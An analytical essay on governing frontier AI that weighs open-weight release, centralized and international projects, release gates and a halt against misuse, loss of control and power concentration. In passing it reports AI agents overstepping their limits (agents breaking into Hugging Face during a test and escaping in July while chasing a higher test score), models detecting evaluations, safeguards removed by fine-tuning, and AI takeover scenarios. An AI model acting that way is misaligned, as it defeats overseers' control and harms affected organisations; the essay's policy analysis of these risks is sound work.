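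On October 16, the ministry proposed export licenses for the weights of leading models. ChinaTalk reads the draft as covering any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on some measure. Kimi K3 is large enough to qualify. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open-weight models.

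China has not yet cut off open releases of its AI models. The ministry says that weights already public are exempt and that open-source exports will receive automatic licenses, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The licensing rules were still a proposal on December 3, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared. But companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies, and Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen without the weights, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could stop the supply of open models. That ability gives Beijing influence over everyone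 who depends on the next release.

If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, nobody would lose the models they had, but those models would fall behind. Suppose open-weight models trail by four months and frontier capability doubles every four months. The best closed model is then twice as capable as the best open one. A year after the last open release, the gap would be 16-fold, or smaller if outsiders had improved the old weights. A country that had built its public services on open models could keep those services running, but would have to negotiate with a closed supplier for anything better.

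### Could openness lead to more control?

Even a reliable supply of open models might concentrate power if it made attacks easy enough. Bostrom (2019) gives the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines that physics had allowed anyone to build a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Most people would never do it, but some among billions would, and cities might not survive.

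Bostrom thinks continued invention could eventually produce something like this. He hypothesizes that, at some level of technology, civilization becomes extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. He thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

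The danger comes from the number of people with access. Suppose a model lets any holder cause a catastrophe, and each holder independently has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. With 1,000 holders, the yearly chance of at least one attempt is 0.1%. With a million holders, it is about 63%, and even a defense that stopped nine in ten attempts would leave a 9.5% chance of catastrophe every year.

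A government facing those odds would have a strong reason to watch everybody. Bostrom considers preventive policing thorough enough to catch almost anyone preparing an attack, which might require constant surveillance of the whole population. Controlled access would require much less surveillance, because a developer can monitor its own service for dangerous requests. Once a million people have the weights, the authorities would have to look inside their homes and laboratories, and a state that did so would have far more power than an AI company has today.

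The argument depends on the assumption that attack will keep taking far fewer resources than defense. This is doubtful in computer security. CrowdStrike, a security company and one of the letter's signatories, said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, but Saxe thinks AI has so far helped defenders more. The assumption fits biology better because of the delay that worries Amodei, although making a weapon with a capable model's help still requires laboratory skill.

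A state could also respond without surveilling everyone. For example, it could control dangerous materials or clean indoor air without reading anyone's messages. Universal surveillance could itself ruin the future that people had accepted it to protect. Bostrom acknowledges that a system able to prevent every attack could also help a despot suppress all protest.

However, a single bad attack could lead governments to tighten control long before civilization is in danger, whether or not the new powers would have prevented it. China's ministry has already defended its export proposal partly by citing the risk of non-state actors misusing AI. This is weak evidence for Bostrom's mechanism, because the proposal restricts companies rather than citizens and, in ChinaTalk's view, is also meant to protect Chinese intellectual property.

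### Losing influence without a ruler

People could also lose power without an attack or a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served people partly because they couldn't function without them. An employer has to pay workers enough to keep them, and a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep most of them reasonably content. If AI does the work, these institutions lose a practical reason to serve people.

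Competition drives the change. If one insurance company lets AI settle every claim, a competitor that keeps people in charge may be slower and more expensive. It would then have to copy the first company or lose its customers, even if its managers dislike the result. States face similar pressure from military and economic rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to spread to others. For instance, companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to shape the law, and a government that taxes those companies instead of wages has less to fear from its voters.

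A free model doesn't restore the income of workers replaced by AI. A translator who loses her job can download the same weights as her former employer, but so can everybody else, so she can't charge much for what she does with them. The income goes to whoever owns something still scarce, such as chips or a large customer base. Open release also lowers the price of AI, which may speed up the replacement of workers, and it leaves no small group of developers who could agree to slow that replacement down.

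People might keep their influence anyway. They would still have votes and property, and a legislature could tax AI companies and share the proceeds. A good AI adviser might help ordinary people understand a complicated law or organize against it, and open weights would let them have one that no company controlled. Because the process would be gradual, people might also have time to notice and respond. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that formal rights would survive for long once the institutions that enforce them stopped depending on people. Their argument is an extrapolation, and history has no example of an economy that could do without human labor. A single project would not avoid the danger either, since its leaders would need other people even less.

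### How much power moves

The baseline already includes open-weight models that trail the frontier by a few months, so people have much of the protection a downloaded copy can offer. Open release at the frontier would remove the remaining delay. A lead of a few months matters more the faster capability grows, so frontier release would do the most to spread power when progress is very fast. But a developer would also give up the most by publishing then. It could use the model privately for months first, and by the time it released the weights, it might no longer matter who had them.

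Access to the same weights doesn't give everyone equal power. If a ministry has 100,000 chips and a newspaper has ten, the ministry can run 10,000 times as many copies of the same model. Open release can even help the ministry, because it no longer depends on a supplier that might refuse. The Department of Defense had to negotiate with Anthropic over mass surveillance or find another company, but nobody needs permission to use an open-weight model for that purpose.

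Open release limits suppliers' power over their customers much more than it limits governments' power over their citizens. Where the main danger is a dominant AI company, it probably reduces the concentration of power overall, provided that developers publish promptly, that they are not all subject to one government and that users can rent compute from several independent hosts. The benefit could disappear if a released model made mass-casualty attacks easy. Where the main danger is a president or general who already has an army and plenty of chips, open weights give the opposition better tools but may help the leader more.

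## Can an intermediate arrangement avoid the tradeoff?

Many arrangements fall between a single project and open release at the frontier. Some control who gets a model and when, while others create an institution to build it. Two other proposals are meant to avoid the choice, one by strengthening defenses and the other by stopping frontier development.

### Defenders first, then everyone

Differential access gives defenders or other trusted users a capability before the public has it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the idea to hacking, using the example of a developer whose model finds complex flaws in code. Vetted security researchers and open-source programmers use the model first, to repair common software before the wider release. Unlike ordinary safeguards, which are mostly meant to stop attackers, this policy also encourages defenders to use the model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing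 put the first step, early access for defenders, into practice.

The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders work. If they fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, about 6% of the initially vulnerable systems are still vulnerable after four months. If halving the number takes six months, 63% are still vulnerable after four months. Z.ai's partners had GLM-5.3 two weeks before the public did. Even at the faster rate, more than 70% would still be vulnerable after two weeks.

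Differential access therefore helps most against misuse where repairs are quick, and much less in biology, where a defense could take years. It may slightly increase racing, because a developer that delays wider release can lose sales to one that doesn't. The larger problem is that somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. A company could favor its business partners. A government could leave out foreign hospitals, or include its own offensive hackers on the grounds that they also protect networks.

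This power is temporary only if the wider release happens. A developer can always find another reason to wait, and each delay extends its partners' advantage. A fixed deadline would prevent that, but it could force the developer to release the model before defenders had finished the repairs. Differential access reduces the tradeoff while the head start lasts, provided people can trust whoever decides who gets early access.

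### Release decided by tested capability

Developers could instead use test results to decide how widely to release each model. Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. Developers would publish the weights of green-zone models, stage or restrict access to yellow-zone models, and suspend the release of red-zone models. They would choose a model's zone based on what it can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how much harm society could absorb.

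The thresholds are stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't undo a mistake. Developers should test both the version they plan to publish and the most dangerous version that a skilled team could make from the weights. Most people couldn't remove a frontier model's safeguards themselves, but they could download an altered copy from someone who has removed them.

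These tests are hard to get right. Tse and colleagues report that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Removing hazardous material before training holds up much better, but a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool. Frontier models also increasingly detect when they are being tested.

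Comparing each model with those already available can also miss how small increases in risk add up. If five releases each make a successful attack 20% more likely, together they make it about two and a half times as likely. The framework therefore recommends periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Since people could remove its safeguards once the weights were public, the main protection from staging was probably the short head start it gave partners. Z.ai also decided for itself when the evaluations were complete, under an approach it had helped write.

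An outside authority could make the decision instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a "release gate", where a regulator would allow or refuse deployment based on independent tests. The regulator could demand more safeguards or further training first, and the government could deny advanced chips to companies that refused to cooperate.

A release gate would lower the risk of misuse if it covered every developer near the frontier. But the regulator could also block a model that was merely inconvenient for the government. Models that passed could spread power fairly safely, while those that failed would stay with their developers. The models that fail are likely to be the most powerful, so the tradeoff would remain where it matters most. The gate would also do nothing about a company that never tried to release its best model. If developers needed approval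 before training, which the same paper proposes as a later step, the government would at least know that such a model was coming.

### A duty to sell and a duty to obey the law

Cotra is more concerned about companies that keep their best models to themselves. She is interested in requiring AI companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally. She is also interested in requiring them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train in a different loyalty. A third party would have to verify compliance with both requirements.

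The duty to sell would remove much of the advantage of secrecy, because customers could buy each new model from the first day the company used it internally. But the company could still run more copies than most customers could afford, and a regulator would have to stop it from setting a price nobody could pay.

But a duty to sell the strongest model conflicts with the power to withhold a dangerous one. If Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5 for their work, the rule would entitle a ransomware gang's front company to buy a model that writes exploits on request. The rule would therefore prevent differential access and release gates unless it exempted dangerous models. That exemption would cover the abilities plotters would most want to keep for themselves, such as cyberattack and weapons development.

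A company could also comply by not using the dangerous model at all. This would discourage false claims of danger, because a company that called a model too dangerous to sell would also lose the use of it. But staff would still need to test the model, and testing can itself cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Staff might also need the model for safety research, which an inspector could find hard to tell apart from ordinary work.

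A narrower rule could require companies to share each internal model with several vetted outsiders, such as competing laboratories, auditors and the legislature. No company would then have exclusive use of its best model, and criminals still couldn't buy it. But whoever chose the outsiders would gain some of the power the rule took from the company.

The duty to sell could also worsen racing because competitors could immediately buy and distill the leader's best model. The leader would then have less time to pause, which is Cotra's own objection to keeping several companies at the same level.

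Training models to obey the law has fewer drawbacks. A law-abiding model should refuse to help a chief executive seize power or a customer commit a crime. This training could reduce both power concentration and misuse as long as the weights stayed private. If the weights became public, further training could remove this obedience like any other safeguard.

The law may be inadequate, though. If Amodei was right that the law did not cover some new kinds of surveillance, a model that followed only the law would have had no reason to refuse them. The law can also be unclear when someone needs an answer. If officials had asked a model in February to help carry out the measures against Anthropic, it could only have guessed whether the measures were legal, since the courts took months to rule and then disagreed.

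AI's obedience to the law protects people better from a company than from a government that can change the law or ignore its courts. Linch, who commented on Cotra's essay, thinks it more likely that the government will partly or fully nationalize the AI companies, and that the executive branch will control what their models are trained to do. Officials would then be enforcing a rule meant mainly to restrain them.

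### One body for initial training

A government could separate the power to build frontier models from the power to profit from them. In one version, a single Western body would do all the initial, most general training. It would also assess each model for catastrophic risks and do whatever further training those assessments required. More than five companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them. The body could not sell services, lobby politicians or do anything else outside its narrow task.

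Western companies would no longer race to train larger models, and customers would still have a choice of suppliers. The body also couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or use the profits to buy influence. However, it would be allowed to make AI agents that do AI research, so that it could assess how dangerous they were. It would therefore have the strongest automated researchers before any of the companies did. Cotra fears much the same advantage in a private company, and the ban on outside activities would restrain the body only while somebody could enforce it.

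Companies would probably still race at the next stage, the reinforcement learning that follows initial training and gives a model much of its skill at long tasks. If six companies competed to do it quickly, each would have a reason to cut precautions. They would also need the weights, or some way to alter them, which would give thieves more places to try to steal them. The central body could take over this stage too, but the companies would then have less to compete on.

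*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how people might supervise a central project, without arguing for or against having one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject new training. Technical teams would report to the board at regular intervals, each time they increased training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Staff could object through a representative who kept their names secret, and both staff and leaders could start an emergency pause.

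The reporting interval makes a large difference. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests after each doubling of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. If a project increased its effective compute 100-fold, those rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

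Such supervision could give outsiders earlier warnings than they get from private companies today. It would still depend on the board staying independent and the president accepting its decisions. Confining the body to initial training reduces the tradeoff in the market for AI, but the tradeoff then reappears in who controls the research agents.

### An international project

Several governments could share control of frontier training so that no single country could use it to dominate the others. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a detailed plan based on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global communications satellite system.

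The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Other countries could join later. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the technical work.

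Countries that stayed out but trained no frontier models would still get cheap access, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

The table compares the plan with Intelsat's original terms, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes them.

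| | Intelsat's interim agreement, 1964 | Proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Important decisions | US votes plus 12.5% from other members, or 8.5% on some matters after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founding members |
| Permanent terms | Negotiations began in 1969 | Within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |

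The United States could make most decisions alone. For major ones, such as what goals to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, it would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. This condition matters because the United States could end up with a two-thirds majority by itself. Late joiners, including companies, could buy 23% of the equity, but companies wouldn't vote. If companies bought all 23% and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5%.

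The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but leaves out the separate condition about founding members, so the other countries might have no veto.

The plan backs up the votes with technical controls. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, for instance through Shamir's secret sharing. To require six of nine founders for decryption, the project would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the secret key, then give each founder one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and the key, but five are consistent with every possible key.

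This protects stored weights better than weights in use. The project would have to decrypt the model to run it, and half the data centers would be in the United States. A US government that seized a decrypted copy wouldn't need the other founders' points. The kill switches defend against such a seizure, but Forethought thinks the United States might not accept them and suggests a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

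Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that these safeguards would matter because, if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it might become a de facto world government. It would be safer for several democracies to hold that position than for one country, because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. Each member's share of the votes would be fixed so that none could gain more by creating digital citizens, and the arrangement would be temporary because people might design a better one later.

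Intelsat shows that a leading country can keep a promise to renegotiate. The United States accepted a 40% limit on its votes in the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, and the American company that had managed the system lost that role. But the United States still needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. A government that controlled superintelligence might not need its partners for anything. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would increase more than 30,000-fold in five years. The other members would then have to persuade the United States to give up power they could no longer take from it.

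The international project would concentrate power less than an American one, but Forethought acknowledges that it would be more centralized than regulated private companies. It would end racing among its members, but to get decisively ahead of everyone else, it would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If China did not join, it might see this as a bid for dominance, as it might a national project.

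The plan may also do little to prevent misuse for some time. The draft treaty requires permission only for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times as many as the largest Chinese runs have used. Unless the project lowered this threshold, Chinese developers could keep training and publishing models such as GLM-5.3 without breaking the treaty. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a multilateral project could keep the technology from spreading, and thought this alone might make such a project undesirable.

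Forethought reports that the plan's author has become more hesitant about it, because AI may speed up its own development less than he expected and commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended. The project would make dictatorship by one country less likely if its voting rules and technical controls held. But the tradeoff would shift to the relationship between the United States and its partners, and outsiders would have to trust all of them.

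### What the Baruch Plan shows about giving up a lead

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

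Each side had good reason to want the other to go first. If the United States had disarmed before inspections began, it would have had little protection against a secret Soviet program. If the Soviet Union had opened its territory first, it would have given up its secrecy while the Americans still had the bomb.

Forethought's project would avoid part of this problem by letting the United States keep most of the votes. That makes the United States more likely to agree, but it gives China less reason to stop its own work. Offering China a real share of control would be closer to what Baruch proposed, but an American president would find it much harder to accept.

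One failed negotiation doesn't prove that all such offers will fail. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to limit some nuclear weapons in the 1970s, when neither had a monopoly and both had something to give up. If AI is similar, agreement may be easier while the American lead is a few months than after one country is far ahead.

### Building defenses first

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed speeding up the development of technologies that protect people. He calls the program d/acc, in which the "d" stands for "defensive", as well as "decentralized" and "democratic", among other things. He prefers defenses, such as better ventilation and more secure software, that don't require everyone to trust a central authority.

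Such measures help no matter how widely people can use the models, and they fit well with capability-based release. Tse and colleagues consider a society's resilience when assigning a model to a zone, so better defenses could make it safe to publish models that would otherwise stay closed.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about this program because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that defenses may arrive too late even against threats they could eventually stop. For example, AI may be able to attack critical computer systems before anyone has used it to secure them all. They also expect superintelligence to make new kinds of weapons possible, and think it overwhelmingly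 likely that at least one will be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

Even if defenders had an independent 90% chance of keeping up with each of 20 dangerous technologies produced by AI, they would keep up with all 20 only about 12% of the time. But defenses overlap, since the same air filter works against many pathogens, and a partial defense can turn a catastrophe into a smaller disaster. The argument is therefore strong against relying on defense alone, but not against investing in it.

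Defenses also do less to reduce the other risks. Secure software might have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have removed the pressure on OpenAI to develop them quickly. Cleaner air wouldn't protect a country from a president with an AI workforce. Buterin's program reduces the tradeoff by making wide access less dangerous, but it includes no plan for controlling the systems that remain too dangerous to share.

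### An internationally agreed halt

Barnett and Scher would prefer a halt over any of these arrangements. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course. The institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people could do so safely, which might take decades.

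The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The largest Chinese runs have used about 20 times the upper limit. People could continue using existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Limits on computing power would not be enough. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then do it without approval. Under the treaty, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and possibly unworkable.

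They therefore want to restrict research that would make general AI systems more capable or help people evade inspection. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to verify such restrictions but deliberately leaves open which research to prohibit. Whoever decided that would have considerable power over what scientists could study.

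A halt would lower the risks of racing and loss of control more directly than the other proposals, for as long as it held. It would also keep more dangerous models from reaching criminals, though it couldn't recall models that are already public. Barnett and Scher, who favor a halt, judge that the risks of loss of control, misuse and war would be low under one. They judge the risk of lasting harmful conditions, such as a permanent authoritarian regime, to be medium, the same as under today's light regulation.

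Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control among countries and making enforcement transparent. Their comparison is persuasive if a controllable superintelligence is close, but if it is far away, a halt would immediately create new surveillance powers to prevent a dictatorship that might never have been possible.

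The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's governing council. Smaller countries would have to trust them to judge violations fairly, and the two powers would each have to trust their own inspectors to catch the other cheating. Council members could respond to a violation with sanctions or, as a last resort, by disrupting the offender's AI program, which could start a war. No one would be allowed to train frontier AI, so no one would have a monopoly on it, but two governments would decide whether training could resume.

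A halt could also prolong existing inequalities. A company with a powerful private model could keep using it, while open-weight developers couldn't train an equivalent without exceeding the limit. Open-weight models that had been a few months behind might then stay behind for as long as the halt lasted.

The problem of who goes first would also return. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, though they estimated in 2025 that the lead would last only about six months if the country paused alone. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter limits as political support grows. Even a complete agreement would leave the chips in place, so a country that broke it might build superintelligence before others could respond. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time a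 violator would need to a decade or more, but would also end many safe uses of AI.

Barnett and Scher suggest building an "off switch" first, meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI work if governments later decide to. Governments could then keep the option of a halt without having to agree now that one is necessary. But the off switch would create much of the same authority, and they list protecting it from an illegitimate power grab as an unsolved problem.

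Scher and colleagues think the conditions for lifting a halt might include years of success in making AI systems safe, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Governments would then have to decide who ran that project and who could use its models. The halt would therefore postpone the choice between centralization and distribution, perhaps until people knew much more about how to control AI.

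## Does any arrangement do better on every threat?

Even people who hope for a halt need some arrangement until governments agree to halt. The table below compares the main candidates with the baseline of several firms under controlled access. Each entry shows whether an arrangement would probably raise or lower a risk, followed by the confidence in that judgment. An entry is marked as disputed if there are serious arguments for both directions and the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The table counts racing under loss of control.

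| Arrangement | Misuse | Loss of control | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | Lower (low) | Disputed | Higher (high) |
| Open release at the frontier | Higher (medium) | Disputed, leaning higher | Disputed, leaning lower |
| Defenders first, then everyone | Lower (medium) | Higher (low) | Higher (low) |
| Release gate run by a regulator | Lower (low) | Lower (low) | Higher (medium) |
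| Duty to sell internal models | Higher (medium) | Higher (medium) | Lower (medium) |
| One body for initial training | Disputed | Disputed | Higher (medium) |
| International project | Lower (low) | Disputed | Higher (medium) |
| Agreed halt | Lower (medium) | Lower (medium) | Disputed |

The effect of a single national project on power is the only entry with high confidence. Open release seems more likely to raise than lower the risk of loss of control, given the agents that escaped in July. Its effect on power depends on whether the main danger is a company or a government.

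Every row except the last contains at least one "higher", so seven of the eight arrangements fail the robustness test. Giving defenders early access fails only because of two small, uncertain effects, while a single national project fails because of the best-supported entry in the table.

The halt comes closest to passing. It does pass on Barnett and Scher's ratings, which put the risk of a lasting authoritarian regime at the same level as under today's regulation. But they rate risks only as low, medium or high, so the risk could rise without changing the rating. A halt passes only if preventing a monopoly on superintelligence reduces power concentration at least as much as the new monitoring powers increase it, and nobody has good evidence on either effect.

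Air cleaning still passes, but it doesn't settle who trains frontier AI or who may use it. A government could add it to any of these arrangements.

### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

In their Forethought research note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared only the first row with the baseline. Even so, they found the overall effect very unclear, and they advised most firmly against being very confident that centralizing would be good.

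They tentatively argue against centralizing because it would concentrate power. They doubt the benefits would make up for this, since the US government could secure and regulate several projects instead, and they don't expect a merger to significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover.

They also say they would be wrong if adequate security were feasible for one project but not for several, or if regulation failed to restrain the separate companies. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They haven't modeled how the risks trade off. Someone who put that chance at 50% might accept most of their reasoning and still want a single project if it made AI takeover even slightly less likely.

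The note was last revised in March 2025. Since then, the release of GLM-5.3, which a Western merger wouldn't have stopped, has weakened one of the main arguments for centralizing, so the note's verdict is probably somewhat stronger now.

The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* deliberately presents only the worries about a single project, but it concedes that decentralized development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

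### An example with invented numbers

When no arrangement does better on every threat, the choice depends on the size of each effect and how bad each outcome would be. The percentages below are invented and only illustrate how to choose using such figures. They are based on the familiar view that centralizing AI reduces misuse and loss of control but concentrates power.

| Arrangement | Misuse | Loss of control | Power concentration | Total |
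|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 2% | 8% | 12% | 10 + 12*w* |
| Several firms | 4% | 10% | 6% | 14 + 6*w* |
| Open release | 8% | 12% | 3% | 20 + 3*w* |

Each percentage is the chance of a catastrophe of that kind. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe, so the power column includes only lasting control by a small group.

The number *w* is how bad lasting control by a small group would be relative to a misuse catastrophe or a loss of control, which the example treats as equally bad. At *w* = 2, for instance, it is twice as bad as either. The total is the sum of the three risks, with the risk of small-group control multiplied by *w*.

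Moving from a single project to several firms adds 4 points of misuse and loss of control and removes 6 points of power concentration, so it is worthwhile if 6*w* is greater than 4, or *w* is above 2/3. Moving from there to open release adds another 6 points of misuse and loss of control and removes only 3 of power concentration, so it is worthwhile if *w* is above 2. The single project is therefore best when *w* is below 2/3, several firms when it is between 2/3 and 2, and open release when it is above 2.

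These results depend on a disputed entry in the first table. If China responded to an American merger by racing harder, a single project might carry more risk of losing control than several firms. Swapping their figures, so that the single project has 10% and several firms have 8%, gives totals of 12 + 12*w* and 12 + 6*w*. Several firms then have the lower total at any *w* above zero. Even someone who is sure that dictatorship is the lesser evil therefore needs to know whether a merger would intensify or ease the race.

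### Rules that seem to avoid weighing the outcomes

A cautious person might not want to put a number on *w*. They could instead compare the highest percentage in each row and choose the option where it is lowest. That percentage is 12 for the single project, 10 for several firms and 12 for open release, so they would choose several firms.

Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best option on a particular threat. The single project has the best figures for misuse and loss of control, but its 12% for power concentration is 9 points worse than open release's 3%. Open release's largest regret is 6 points, on misuse. Having several firms is never more than 3 points worse than the best option, so it is the best choice under this rule too.

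Both rules still depend on *w*, because comparing 12% in one column with 10% in another assumes the two outcomes are equally bad. If *w* is below 5/6, the single project's weighted power figure is below 10, and the worst-entry rule selects that project instead. The regret rule selects several firms over a wider range of *w*, from 2/9 to 2. When *w* is above 2, both rules select open release.

The rules also discard information. Under the worst-entry rule, an arrangement with a 10% risk of each of the three catastrophes would tie with the several-firms arrangement, even though its risks of misuse and power concentration were much higher. Decision theorists normally apply these rules to different ways the world might be, only one of which is true. But misuse, loss of control and power concentration can all threaten the same world, so a low figure for the worst of them is not very reassuring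 if the others are nearly as high.

### The middle in a close race

Several firms do well in the example partly because their risk of losing control is between those of the other two options, but it need not be. If the firms were only weeks apart and all cut safety work to stay ahead, their risk might rise from 10% to 14% while the risks of the other options stayed the same.

The total for several firms would then be 18 + 6*w*. They would beat the single project only if *w* were above 4/3 and open release only if *w* were below 2/3, so they would never be the best option. As *w* rises, the best option would switch directly from the single project to open release at *w* = 10/9, where both total about 23.3 and several firms total about 24.7.

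Less than that is enough to eliminate the middle option. Once its risk of losing control exceeds about 12.7%, it is no longer best at any *w*. At 14%, its largest regret rises to 6 points, the same as open release's. It also has the highest single figure in the table, so an intermediate arrangement for who holds the models doesn't guarantee an intermediate level of risk.

The result holds only if the close race does not also raise the figure for open release. It might not, since companies may care less about losing if they expect the winner to publish its model. But the same companies would still be training frontier systems, and if their race raised that figure from 12% to 16%, several firms would again be best for *w* between 4/3 and 2.

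### How bad is a human takeover?

People who have thought about *w* disagree even on whether it is above or below 1. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans toward thinking a takeover by people would be worse. He argues that developers reward AI systems for seeming kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded people for being selfish. He also argues that people are more likely to be sadistic or vengeful, and that an AI able to seize the world would probably make fewer disastrous mistakes once it ruled.

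We should compare the AI systems and the people that would actually seize power, and both are likely to be worse than average. Davidson accepts that this makes AI takeover look worse, because a takeover would mean that an important part of the AI's training had failed. But he thinks developers might still have given the AI mostly decent values and failed only to make it accept human control. He also expects the people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed.

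His argument relies heavily on the good behavior of current chat models. He acknowledges that future systems may get most of their later training from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. The July agents, which were pursuing a higher test score, are consistent with that concern. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

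This disagreement may not matter in the original example, because someone with *w* = 0.8 and someone with *w* = 1.5 would both choose several firms. But in the close race, the first would choose a single project and the second would choose open release.

### How far experts differ on the risks

The likelihood of each catastrophe is just as uncertain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated whichever of the 24 risks they claimed expertise in. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years.

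An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the risks closest to the ones compared here, first if organizations continued as they were and then if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk in the study | Existing practices (95% interval) | Pragmatic precautions |
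|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

On average, the panel didn't think any of these threats was much greater than the others. But the intervals show only the uncertainty in the average, and individual opinions varied much more widely. Eighty people claimed expertise in power centralization. If they all rated it, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 29 percentage points, well above the average of 18%. Most of them probably gave figures below the average, while a minority gave very high ones. According to the study, the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and much less about the typical amount of harm.

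Disagreement of this size can reverse the choice in the invented example. The total depends on *w* multiplied by the chance of power concentration, so tripling that chance under every arrangement has the same effect as tripling *w*. The single project is best when *w* is at most 2/3 and open release is best when *w* is at least 2, so a threefold disagreement about likelihood can move someone from the single project to open release.

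Each expert listed the three risks that worried them most, and no risk appeared on more than about a quarter of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 26.8%, followed by power centralization, at 23.5%.

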